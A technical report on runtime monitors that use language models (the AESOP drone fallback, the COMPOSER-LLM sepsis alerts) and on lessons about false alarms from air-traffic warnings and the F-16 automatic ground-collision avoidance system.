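Sinha and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a drone using AESOP never exceeds the limits on its state and commands and always has at least one escape within reach. Under the same assumptions, if the large model chooses an escape, the drone arrives there within T + 1 time steps of the alarm, where T is the number of steps the controller plans ahead.

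The proof applies the same argument at every step. If the drone has a complete route to an escape region now, the rest of that route is still valid after one step. The drone can remain in any escape region, for example by staying on the ground, so the controller can always add one more step of staying there. After an alarm, the controller shortens its plans by one step at a time, which keeps all the escape routes valid until the answer arrives.

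The theorem assumes that the drone starts with a valid escape route and that the dynamics model is exact. Real drones do not behave exactly as predicted. Close to a surface, the air from the rotors pushes a drone upwards, and the model left this effect out. In the real flights, this push significantly disturbed the drone when it tried to land on the blue box.

The theorem also assumes that the answer never takes longer than K. For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues timed 500 queries and set K at the 95th percentile, so about one query in 20 would take longer. If delays are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one late answer in 20 alarms. No answers came late in their flights. Delays can vary much more than this. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reported an average delay of 6.0 seconds and a maximum of 25.2 seconds in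 125 trials with a wheeled robot.

Sinha and colleagues leave the handling of late answers to future work. One simple solution could be for the drone to take a default escape route, since all the routes are still open when the time runs out. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, use a similar default on a small harbour vessel, which holds its position and notifies the operator if the model times out or gives an invalid answer.

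The theorem does not guarantee that either model's judgements are correct. If the small model misses the fire on the roof, or the large one classifies it as harmless, the drone can land on the burning roof even when every condition of the theorem holds. AESOP is similar to runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified component takes over from a complex one, but in AESOP an unverified language model chooses what happens next.

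### A threshold that could trigger an alarm every second

A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 5% of normal observations. At 20 checks a second, that would be one false alarm a second if observations were independent. Each alarm slows the drone until the large model answers. If another false alarm came about a second after each answer, the drone would spend three quarters of its time waiting for GPT-3.5, which has an average delay of 3.1 seconds, or 95% of its time waiting for GPT-4.

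False alarms come in clusters, as they do in telemetry. There might be none for minutes over a familiar scene, but a harmless new object could trigger another alarm as soon as the large model had dismissed the first. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from each dismissal, so that the same object does not trigger the large model twice. However, a wrong dismissal would then suppress later correct alarms.

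The 5% false-positive rate also applies only to scenes like the stored ones. In a driving simulation, Sinha and colleagues removed from the store all normal images of the roads where anomalies later appeared. The false-positive rate rose from 5% to 57% for an anomaly detector that embedded the images directly. It rose only to 19% for one that embedded descriptions of the scene, probably because a description omits most of the visual differences between roads. However, that detector received correct lists of the objects in view. With descriptions from the actual object detector, its accuracy on familiar roads was only about 70%.

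A stricter threshold is the most obvious remedy. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would mean allowing one in 72,000 checks, which requires a threshold at about the 99.9986th percentile. Estimating that threshold would take far more than 72,000 independent normal observations, and the monitor would miss more real anomalies. For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the anomalies in a separate set of test images, but this method requires examples of anomalies.

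Counting false alarms per flight is also better than counting them per check. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on robot monitors, defines the false-positive rate as the share of successful runs with at least one alarm. A one-minute flight has 1,200 checks. To keep 95% of normal flights free of alarms, the false-alarm rate per check could be at most about 4 in 100,000, again assuming independence.

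Another remedy is to accumulate evidence over several checks. A cumulative-sum rule adds up how far recent scores have been above normal and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A brief glitch has little effect, but a small, lasting change triggers an alarm. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) compares triggers for a language model on computer-network data. A plain threshold called the model for 10.0% of the data, and the cumulative sum called it for 2.4%. Some of these calls were for real attacks, so the figures are not false-positive rates. Accumulating evidence takes time, which is a drawback for a drone.

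The large model also filters out false alarms, but it causes the drone to miss more dangers. If the small model flags 95% of dangerous scenes and the large one recognises 89% of those, the drone reacts to only about 85% of the dangers. The same 2026 paper on triggers reports that in 20 of 1,600 diagnoses, the anomaly score was high but the language model rated the severity as low or medium. It recommends escalating automatically when the score is high but the rating is low. On a drone, escalating could mean taking the default escape.

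Sentinel, a monitor for robots, instead raises an alarm if either of its two detectors does. The detectors are a fast check for erratic movement and a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Sentinel caught every failure in a test where a robot had to close a box, but also raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. The vision-language models raised many false alarms when given a single image and far fewer when given video.

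### Delays in newer systems

Newer models are more capable than GPT-4 was in 2024, but many still take a long time to answer. Christensen and colleagues tested models on 40 harbour scenes with hazards such as a fire or a flag that warns of divers. GPT-4.1 took 5.7 seconds on average and scored 0.83 for scene understanding. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting took 59 seconds and scored 0.87, a difference well within the margin of error.

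Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the machine's speed and the space around it. Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models*, express this as

longest acceptable delay = e_max / v,

where v is the drone's speed and e_max is how far it can stray and still recover. In their simulated indoor flights, the drone could stray 2.5 metres at half a metre a second, so the limit was five seconds. A language model gave the drone navigation advice while a conventional controller kept it stable.

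Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters took 3.3 seconds to answer on a desktop computer and 31.4 seconds on a laptop with half as much graphics memory. The drone completed all its missions with the desktop but only 31% with the laptop. A much smaller model answered within 2.4 seconds on the laptop, and the drone completed 80% of its missions. However, only about one in six of that model's answers had the required format, and the controller discarded the rest, so those missions probably succeeded mostly because of the conventional controller.

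A car has much less time. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) reduced the delay of a 7-billion-parameter model from about 25 seconds to 0.5 seconds. They stored most of its parameters in four bits each, used a faster method of computation and limited the answer to a word or so. A different four-bit format performed competitively on still images but reduced the model's recall on video to 10.6%, so an operator would need to test the exact compressed version that will run in the vehicle.

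Members of the same group later built a slower monitor that reasons in writing, described in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026). A model works out what a car should do in an unusual scene, and its answer is then compared with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77% of wrong actions and flagged 12% of correct ones. In a variant of the test, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road. Those failures are usually more dangerous. Half of the answers in that variant took longer than 46.9 seconds on a data-centre GPU, and a tenth took longer than 110.6 seconds.

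The next table shows how far each machine would travel before the model's answer arrived if it did not slow down. Each distance is speed multiplied by delay, and the cars' speed of 50 kilometres an hour is an assumption.

| System | Speed | Delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP in simulation, assumed limit | 2.5 m/s | 1.5 s | 4 m |
| The same drone with GPT-4's measured delay | 2.5 m/s | 18.9 s | 47 m |
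| Sodre and colleagues, desktop | 0.5 m/s | 3.3 s | 1.7 m |
| Sodre and colleagues, laptop | 0.5 m/s | 31.4 s | 16 m |
| Christensen and colleagues, trials on the water | 0.5 m/s | 30 s | 15 m |
| Runwal and colleagues | 13.9 m/s | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 13.9 m/s | 46.9 s | 650 m |

The harbour vessel moves slowly, but Christensen and colleagues name the half-minute delay as the main limitation of their trials on the water. The vessel cannot always stop to wait for the operator, and stopping can add to the danger. People who rated the 40 harbour scenes found holding position acceptable in only 45% of them. A monitor that takes 47 seconds is too slow to prevent a collision, though it could help engineers review recorded drives.

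Monitors without a language model can be much faster. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a program that checked 60 formal rules on a real car during two hours of driving. It ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Each round of checks had to finish within 11.76 milliseconds, and 99% took less than 10.71 milliseconds. Such rules can cover only what the car's software already measures, so a rule about fire hoses would need a fire hose detector.

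### Doing the slow work before the alarm

Some of the slow reasoning can happen before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea in FORTRESS, a system from the group behind AESOP. During normal flight, a vision-language model takes about 6 seconds to look for places to land. Another model takes 4 to 16 seconds, depending on which model is used, to list dangers that might arise, such as high temperatures or people nearby.

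When a separate monitor raises the alarm, an embedding model compares what is near each possible path with the listed dangers, and a planner finds a safe route. These steps don't require waiting for a large model to answer. On a real drone, the comparison took 0.011 seconds and the planning 1.28 seconds on average.

The comparison can be accurate, depending on the embedding model. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best embedding model recognised 82% of dangerous scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, prompted about each scene directly, recognised all the dangerous scenes but flagged 30% of the safe ones. The embedding model that did best on invented boat scenes recognised 97% of the dangers there but only 59% on the robot's data. An operator would need examples of dangerous scenes from the actual setting to choose an embedding model.

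The scene can also change after the model has prepared its suggestions. A roof that was empty when the model suggested it may have people on it a minute later, so FORTRESS still relies on its object detector to spot them. *See&Say* (2026), a system that looks for safe places for drones to drop packages, has a similar problem. The paper proposes running the vision-language model every 15 seconds and describes this as sufficient for monitoring the drop zone. A person walking at normal speed covers about 20 metres in that time, so a faster detector would have to watch for people between checks. The paper suggests adding one for situations that need a quicker response.

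## A hospital sepsis alert that includes a language model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It accounts for one in three hospital deaths in the United States. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Many hospitals therefore run programs that calculate each patient's risk from the electronic health record and alert staff when it is high. One such program, at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), now includes a language model. Staff there have been responding to its alerts for months, making it a rare example of a language model in a working monitor.

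### The Epic model's reported and measured accuracy

Sepsis programs had a poor record before language models arrived. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a statistical formula from the health-records company Epic Systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its recall (called sensitivity in medicine) was 33%, and its precision was 12%.

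Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the two results to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

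A model trained this way can score well by picking up signs that staff are already worried. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. In the Michigan test, the model identified only 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check 38 patients with alerts to find one they could have treated sooner because of the alert.

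*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. COVID-19 may have changed the mix of patients so much that the model no longer suited them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The median warning time ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours.

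The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 points out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first.

### When the language model reads the notes

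Most sepsis programs ignore the notes that doctors and nurses write. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe COMPOSER-LLM, which uses them. It builds on COMPOSER, a neural network that UCSD's emergency departments already used. Every hour, COMPOSER takes a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medication and other details and calculates a risk score for sepsis in the next four hours. The score determines the next step:

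- Below 0.5, there is no alert.
- Above 0.75, the system alerts a nurse without using the language model's findings.
- Between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model reads the notes, and its findings determine whether there is an alert.

On its own, COMPOSER used a single threshold of 0.6. The language model can therefore prevent some alerts that COMPOSER would have raised and add others for patients just below the old threshold. It cannot block the strongest alerts, whereas the large model in the drone monitor AESOP can dismiss any alarm.

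The language model, an open model called Mixtral 8x7B, checks the notes for signs and symptoms from a list of 51, such as fever, jaundice and low blood pressure. It does not make the diagnosis. For each sign or symptom, a search program finds the five most relevant passages, and the model answers yes or no with a short reason. It answers three times, and the majority answer counts. In an example from *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* (2025), the model found a blood pressure of 73/40, a raised white cell count and a suspected urinary infection, but no fever.

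An ordinary program then ranks 19 diagnoses by probability. One is severe sepsis, and the others are conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure, influenza and pancreatitis. For each diagnosis D, the program uses Bayes' rule:

P(D | S) = P(D) · P(S | D) / P(S), with P(S | D) = Π P(Sᵢ | D),

where S is the set of signs the model found and P(Sᵢ | D) is the probability of sign i in a patient with that diagnosis. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the five most probable diagnoses and the model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

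The formula treats the signs as independent, so two effects of the same inflammation count as separate evidence. The team also tuned the probabilities on a month of past data, so the values may not make medical sense. Shashikumar and Nemati's *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis* lists the values for a simpler version of the system. Organ dysfunction has a probability of zero in patients with sepsis, so the formula, taken literally, would rule out sepsis in any patient with organ dysfunction, even though it is part of the definition of sepsis.

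The model's answers can be wrong too. Two doctors on the team checked its answers for 50 patients and found no significant fabrications. But in an example that Shashikumar and Nemati give, Mixtral described a patient's blood pressure and pulse as normal, then cited low blood pressure and a fast pulse as evidence of organ dysfunction. Taking the majority of three answers removes occasional errors, but not errors the model makes every time.

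### Results on past patients and in a silent trial

The team first tested the system on patients from October to December 2023, then ran it on live data in two emergency departments from 1 May to 15 June 2024. Staff did not see the alerts during this shadow-mode trial, but the model had to work with unfinished notes, as it would in real use.

The table compares COMPOSER alone with two versions that use the language model. The "sepsis only" version calculates the probability of sepsis without ranking it against other diagnoses.

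| | Recall | Precision | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patients, COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| Past patients, sepsis only | 72.1% | 31.9% | 0.021 |
| Past patients, 19 diagnoses | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| Silent trial, COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| Silent trial, sepsis only | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
| Silent trial, 19 diagnoses | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

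The rate of false alarms per patient-hour is the number of false alarms divided by the total hours of monitoring across all patients. It translates directly into work for the staff. In a unit with 20 such patients, a rate of 0.0086 means about four false alarms a day, compared with 16 for COMPOSER alone. Over the silent trial, the published percentages imply about 70 false alerts instead of 290, with about 100 correct alerts in either case.

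The team also tried asking the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis. On past patients, recall fell to 34% and precision was 35%. Scores above 0.75 still triggered alerts in this version, so those alerts can account for at most 34% of the sepsis cases. More than half of COMPOSER-LLM's correct alerts on past patients therefore depended on the language model. If the model were unavailable and nothing replaced it, the system would miss most cases.

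The upper limit, set at 0.75, determines how much influence the language model has. On past patients, raising the limit from 0.6 to 0.8 increased precision from 25% to 65% but reduced recall from 83% to 65%.

### How much of the improvement is real

The improvement in precision is less certain than it looks, because the study counted correct and false alerts by different rules. For patients with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five diagnoses. For patients without sepsis, an alert counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. If it ranked third for one of these patients, the system would alert a nurse, but the study would not count a false alarm.

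The sepsis-only version has no ranking, so this rule cannot improve its results. In the silent trial, that version raised precision from 25% to 36% and cut false alarms by about two fifths, which is a safer estimate of what the language model adds.

The recall figures are too high for another reason. The study included only patients who scored above 0.5 at least once, so it left out any sepsis patients whom COMPOSER always rated low-risk. Shashikumar and colleagues compare their recall of 72% with 33% for the Epic model, but the Michigan test that produced the Epic figure had no such filter. The filter does not affect precision, because the excluded patients would not have triggered alerts.

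Two doctors on the team also reviewed 50 of the false alerts and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. In an essay about the system, *COMPOSER-LLM*, the team argues that this raises the "effective" precision above 80%. However, when the score is uncertain, the system sends an alert only if the model finds a suspected bacterial infection in the notes, so the result is partly a consequence of the system's design.

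This requirement also raises the question of whether staff learn anything new from the alerts. In a separate analysis of patients for whom clinicians had already ordered a blood culture and antibiotics, COMPOSER alone had a precision of 58.4% in the silent trial, about the same as COMPOSER-LLM had for all patients. The language model may therefore help partly by detecting that a doctor already suspects an infection, which is the weakness that made the Epic model look better than it was. It probably does more than that, since it raised precision to 81% in this group too, though the uneven counting rule may have inflated that figure.

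Some alerts would also come too late to help much. Shashikumar and colleagues report no warning times, but the predictions start two hours after a patient's first assessment. Half of the sepsis patients in the silent trial met the criteria within 2.3 hours, so an alert could come at most about 20 minutes before they did. In uncertain cases, the system has to wait until someone has started writing the notes.

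### Alerts that staff could see

UCSD switched from COMPOSER to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024, this time with alerts that staff could see and answer. A conference abstract, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), compares the next eight months with the previous 20. The share of alerts that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but that difference could be due to chance.

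The smaller share of dismissed alerts is encouraging, although it is expected from a system that looks for suspected infection in the notes. However, the average number of alerts rose from about 127 a month in the first period (2,539 in total) to about 247 in the second (1,978 in total), whereas the silent trial had suggested that it would fall by more than half. The increase could come from more patients or a different way of counting, but the abstract doesn't explain it. The number of dismissed alerts therefore rose from about 35 a month to about 50, even though their share fell.

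Other changes at the hospital may also have affected the results. From December 2024, the same two departments took part in a randomised trial, described in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*. Some of their doctors received feedback on their sepsis care from a separate language-model system, which could have led them to give antibiotics sooner.

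Sepsis alerts in general may save lives. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites an analysis of 22 studies in which emergency-department alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. UCSD's introduction of the original COMPOSER was associated with a 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths. Neither the silent trial nor the abstract shows whether adding a language model saves more lives, and both come from a single health system. Shashikumar and Nemati suggest randomised trials to test this.

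### A monitor cleared in 2026

The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that software counts as a medical device in the United States if it detects sepsis and raises an alarm. One concern is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which increases when people have little time. A commercial version of COMPOSER-LLM would presumably need FDA clearance.

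In April 2026, the FDA cleared a sepsis monitor that Bayesian Health calls the first continuous one to receive clearance. The FDA's (2026) summary describes a machine-learning program with 115 inputs and mentions no language model. In a study of 7,732 hospital visits, the monitor caught 185 of 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4%. It missed the study's target of a 95% confidence interval entirely above 80%, since the interval began at 74.2%. The FDA cleared it anyway, based on the evidence as a whole. The company has a plan to track the monitor's performance in use. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had approved an additional payment for the monitor.

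The monitor detected sepsis much better than the Epic model did at Michigan. It caught more than twice the share of sepsis cases and flagged 10.5% of the visits without sepsis, compared with 17% for the Epic model. Only 11.7% of its alerts were correct, almost the same as the Epic model's 12%. That share was low mainly because only 3% of the visits involved sepsis, compared with 7% of the stays at Michigan.

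### What carries over to machines

COMPOSER-LLM uses a conventional model for numerical data and a language model only for text. This division would also suit a satellite, since language models have done poorly on raw telemetry. A conventional detector could raise the alarm, and the language model could check the command log for a planned manoeuvre that explains it. As at UCSD, the strongest alarms could go straight to a person. The language model might not have to be large. In the sepsis-only version, a model with 8 billion parameters matched Mixtral's precision on a server that cost $1.21 an hour instead of $5.67.

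Text about a machine is less informative than text about a patient. A doctor's notes contain observations from examining the patient, such as confusion or abdominal pain, which may not appear in the numerical data. A satellite's log records commands and plans, but nobody can examine the satellite. When a new fault appears, there may be no text about it until an operator notices it in the telemetry.

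Sepsis is also much more common than satellite faults. The silent trial included 139 cases in six and a half weeks, while a satellite with eight anomalies a year would take 17 years to produce as many. The low base rate of satellite faults would also reduce precision. At the silent trial's rate of 0.0086 false alarms an hour, one satellite would have about 75 false alarms a year. If the monitor caught 71% of the eight anomalies, its precision would be 7%.

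A sepsis alert can leave clinicians hours to respond, and they can examine the patient or order a blood test before deciding on treatment. Ground operators may have as much time to respond to a slowly developing satellite fault, but they usually have only more telemetry to check. A drone in flight doesn't allow that much time, and no one is beside it to inspect it.

Machine alarms are easier to evaluate than sepsis alerts in one respect. The usual criteria for sepsis require clinicians to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert can influence those orders and so make the model look more accurate than it is. A gyroscope breaks down whether or not an alarm has sounded, so engineers who later find the cause can judge the alarm independently of how the operators responded.

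## Ground-collision warnings and the cost of false alarms

Since the 1970s, air traffic controllers in the United States have had automatic warnings of aircraft flying too low. These systems use fixed calculations rather than a language model, but their history is relevant to any monitor because people tend to ignore or switch off one that raises too many false alarms.

### The silenced warning at Guam

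On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early on its night approach to Guam and hit a hill about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

Controllers at Guam had a system to warn them of this danger. The minimum safe altitude warning compares an aircraft's altitude with a terrain map and alerts a controller, who must then warn the pilots, if the aircraft is too low or soon will be. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed the system in 1990, it covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, but controllers thought that many of its alerts were false. The FAA therefore changed the software to suppress all alerts within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The change took effect in February 1995 and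 was supposed to be temporary. The system then covered only a ring one nautical mile wide, which was far from the runway and made up 3.6% of the original area.

In a simulation with the original settings, the warning came 64 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the radar controller to call the tower, the tower to warn the crew, and the crew to climb. A second radar display did show a warning, but only 6 seconds before impact, and the controller was not monitoring the flight.

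The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the crew and listed the suppressed warning as a contributing factor. The aircraft had its own warning system, which called out "minimums" 12 seconds before impact. If the crew had begun to climb immediately, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet, but the engines' thrust began to increase only 4 seconds before impact. When the same system warned that the aircraft was descending too fast, the first officer replied "sink rate okay". So the crew might also have dismissed a warning from the ground, although it would have come much earlier and from a person.

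FAA inspectors missed two chances to restore the warning. In July 1995 they recorded the suppression as an "informational" item, which required no action, and they did not mention it in their April 1997 report. Earlier, in 1989, an airliner had struck transmission cables near Kansas City's airport, in an area where the FAA had suppressed the same type of warning. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, and in January 1994 the NTSB accepted the FAA's new guidance as a sufficient response. That same month, the FAA delivered the modified software to Guam.

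The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or one every 80 minutes. Their complaint was evidently justified, but there were other remedies besides silencing almost the whole system. Other places have the same problem as Guam. Tang, Robinson and Denery write in *Tactical Conflict Detection in Terminal Airspace* that where false alerts are frequent, controllers often have to work without Conflict Alert, which warns that two aircraft may come too close, or with a weakened version of it.

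### Experiments with unreliable alarms

People who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly to a true one or ignore it. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and several laboratory experiments have produced it. In *Separation Management*, a study for the FAA, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) collected experiments that compared people's performance with and without an imperfect automatic aid. The table shows some of the results. Each effect in the table is the difference in performance, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means the aid helped. Where an experiment measured performance in several ways, the table gives each result or the range.

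| Task | Aid's errors | Share of verdicts correct | Precision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, students | false alarms only | 60% | 56% | −2.23, −2.37 |
| Simulated flight, students | misses only | 60% | 100% | −1.01, 0.37 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | false alarms only | 75% | 75% | 0.49 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | misses only | 67% | 100% | 0.07 |
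| Baggage screening, volunteers | both | 78% | 47% | 0.61 to 2.46 |
| Visual search, students | both | 75% | 23% | 1.02, 1.84 |

In the flight experiment, both versions of the aid were right 60% of the time, but only the one with false alarms made performance significantly worse. The visual search aid helped even though more than three quarters of its alarms were false.

A likely reason is how much else people had to do. People did worse with the aid in 9 of the 34 comparisons that Rein and colleagues collected, all of them involving a secondary task done while operating an aircraft or drone. The aid helped in all 19 comparisons where people had only one task. However, the nine negative results come from two studies by the same research group, so some other feature of those studies could be responsible.

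In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an aid has to be to do more good than harm. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each from −2 to 2, depending on whether people did significantly worse or better with the aid. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to make performance worse than better.

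Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with the sizes of the effects instead of the scores. Their line was

d = 7.11R − 4.64,

where d is the effect and R the reliability. It crosses zero at R = 0.65, but the confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation between results. Without the two studies that found harm, there would have been no crossing point to estimate. The 70% figure is therefore a rough average over very different tasks.

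An unreliable aid can be worse than none, and one explanation is that people rely on it too much. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), people may continue to depend on an aid with a reliability below about 75%, even when they would do better without its advice.

The 70% figure is also easy to misapply. Reliability in these studies means the share of all verdicts that are correct, including silence when nothing is wrong, so almost any monitor reaches 70% when faults are rare. The example satellite monitor does so despite raising nearly 4,000 false alarms for each real anomaly.

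The FAA had this difficulty with Conflict Probe, a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Conflict Probe exceeded the 65% threshold when Rein and colleagues counted every case in which it correctly gave no alert, but fell below it when they counted none of these cases. They also looked for a minimum precision, but found no reliable relationship between precision and the benefit of an aid. A satellite operator therefore cannot simply take a threshold from this research.

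### Controllers who still responded

The cry-wolf effect was much harder to find in real air traffic control. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks from around the time of 495 conflict alerts. Of these alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% at one control centre to 58% at another.

Controllers at the centres with the highest shares of false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these were true alerts or that the controllers responded more slowly. Either result would have suggested that false alerts had undermined the controllers' trust. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. The conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found no link between a centre's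 share of false alerts and the number of times aircraft came too close to each other.

These results are compatible with the experiments. Keeping aircraft apart is a controller's main task, so an alert is a second opinion that the controller can quickly check on the radar screen. In the experiments where the aid did harm, people were busy with something else. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system to warn them but were less likely to act on its alerts. Satellite operators are often in a similar position, since nobody can watch tens of thousands of parameters at once.

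Studies of alerts also miss the ones that somebody has switched off. At Guam, the loss of trust led to a software change that suppressed most alerts, not to slow responses by individual controllers. A study of controllers' responses there in 1996 would have had very few alerts to examine. If the FAA tends to suppress alerts where false ones are most common, a study of the remaining alerts will understate the problem.

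A few hundred alerts are also too few to reveal a rare failure. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) mentions 11 accident investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which the NTSB concluded that controllers had missed an alert or not acted on it properly. False alarms may have contributed to some of these failures, but a quiet loudspeaker or a heavy workload could also explain them.

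### The F-16's automatic pull-up

A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, which makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a fighter is diving at 100 metres a second and the pilot needs three seconds to understand a warning and pull up. The warning has to sound 300 metres higher than the point where an automatic system would have to act. In low-level flying, it would sound during many dives that the pilot was about to pull out of anyway.

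In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) argue that any large further reduction in accidents requires a system that can take control. The US Air Force estimated that accidentally flying into the ground caused 75% of F-16 fatalities and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*.

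The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, as Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*. It then returns control to the pilot. The developers ranked its design criteria in this order:

1. Do no harm. The system should take over only if it is reasonably certain that its manoeuvre will not make the situation worse.
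2. Do not impede the pilot. Normal missions should be free of nuisance activations.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. An unexpected pull-up during a low-level attack could spoil the mission or cause an accident, and pilots would not want to fly with a system that did this. Designers can also use the order to decide doubtful cases. If the position data may be wrong, for example, the system should leave the pilot in control, even though it will then fail to prevent some crashes. The engineers who advised on ESA's benchmark similarly gave top priority to avoiding false alarms.

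The developers tested the second criterion as well as the third. In 1998, they flew 29 flights with over 350 test manoeuvres, partly to find out where the system might interfere with ordinary tactical flying. A later test programme included more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. The pilots flew typical F-16 accident profiles to check that the system would act, and flew at low level to check for "nuisance fly-ups", which the article defines as unwarranted activations. On the last flight, the aircraft flew low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor without any nuisance activations.

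These low-level flights tested for false alarms much better than the same number of hours at high altitude would have. An equivalent test for a satellite monitor would include many manoeuvres, eclipses and instrument changes.

Deciding which activations are "unwarranted" still requires a standard. One possibility would be to ask test pilots for the latest point at which they would have pulled up, and to count an activation as a nuisance only if it came before that point.

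*Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the system was still in testing more than 25 years after the Defense Department, NASA and Lockheed Martin began working together. The system had saved a test aircraft in 1995, and the Air Force announced that it would begin fielding it in the autumn of 2014.

In service, Auto GCAS has saved at least one pilot who could not have responded to a warning. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness from high acceleration. The system took over and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, rolled the aircraft upright. Such rescues show that the system can prevent crashes, but to judge its credibility, one would also need the number of unnecessary activations per flight hour in normal service.

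### A nuisance-alarm budget

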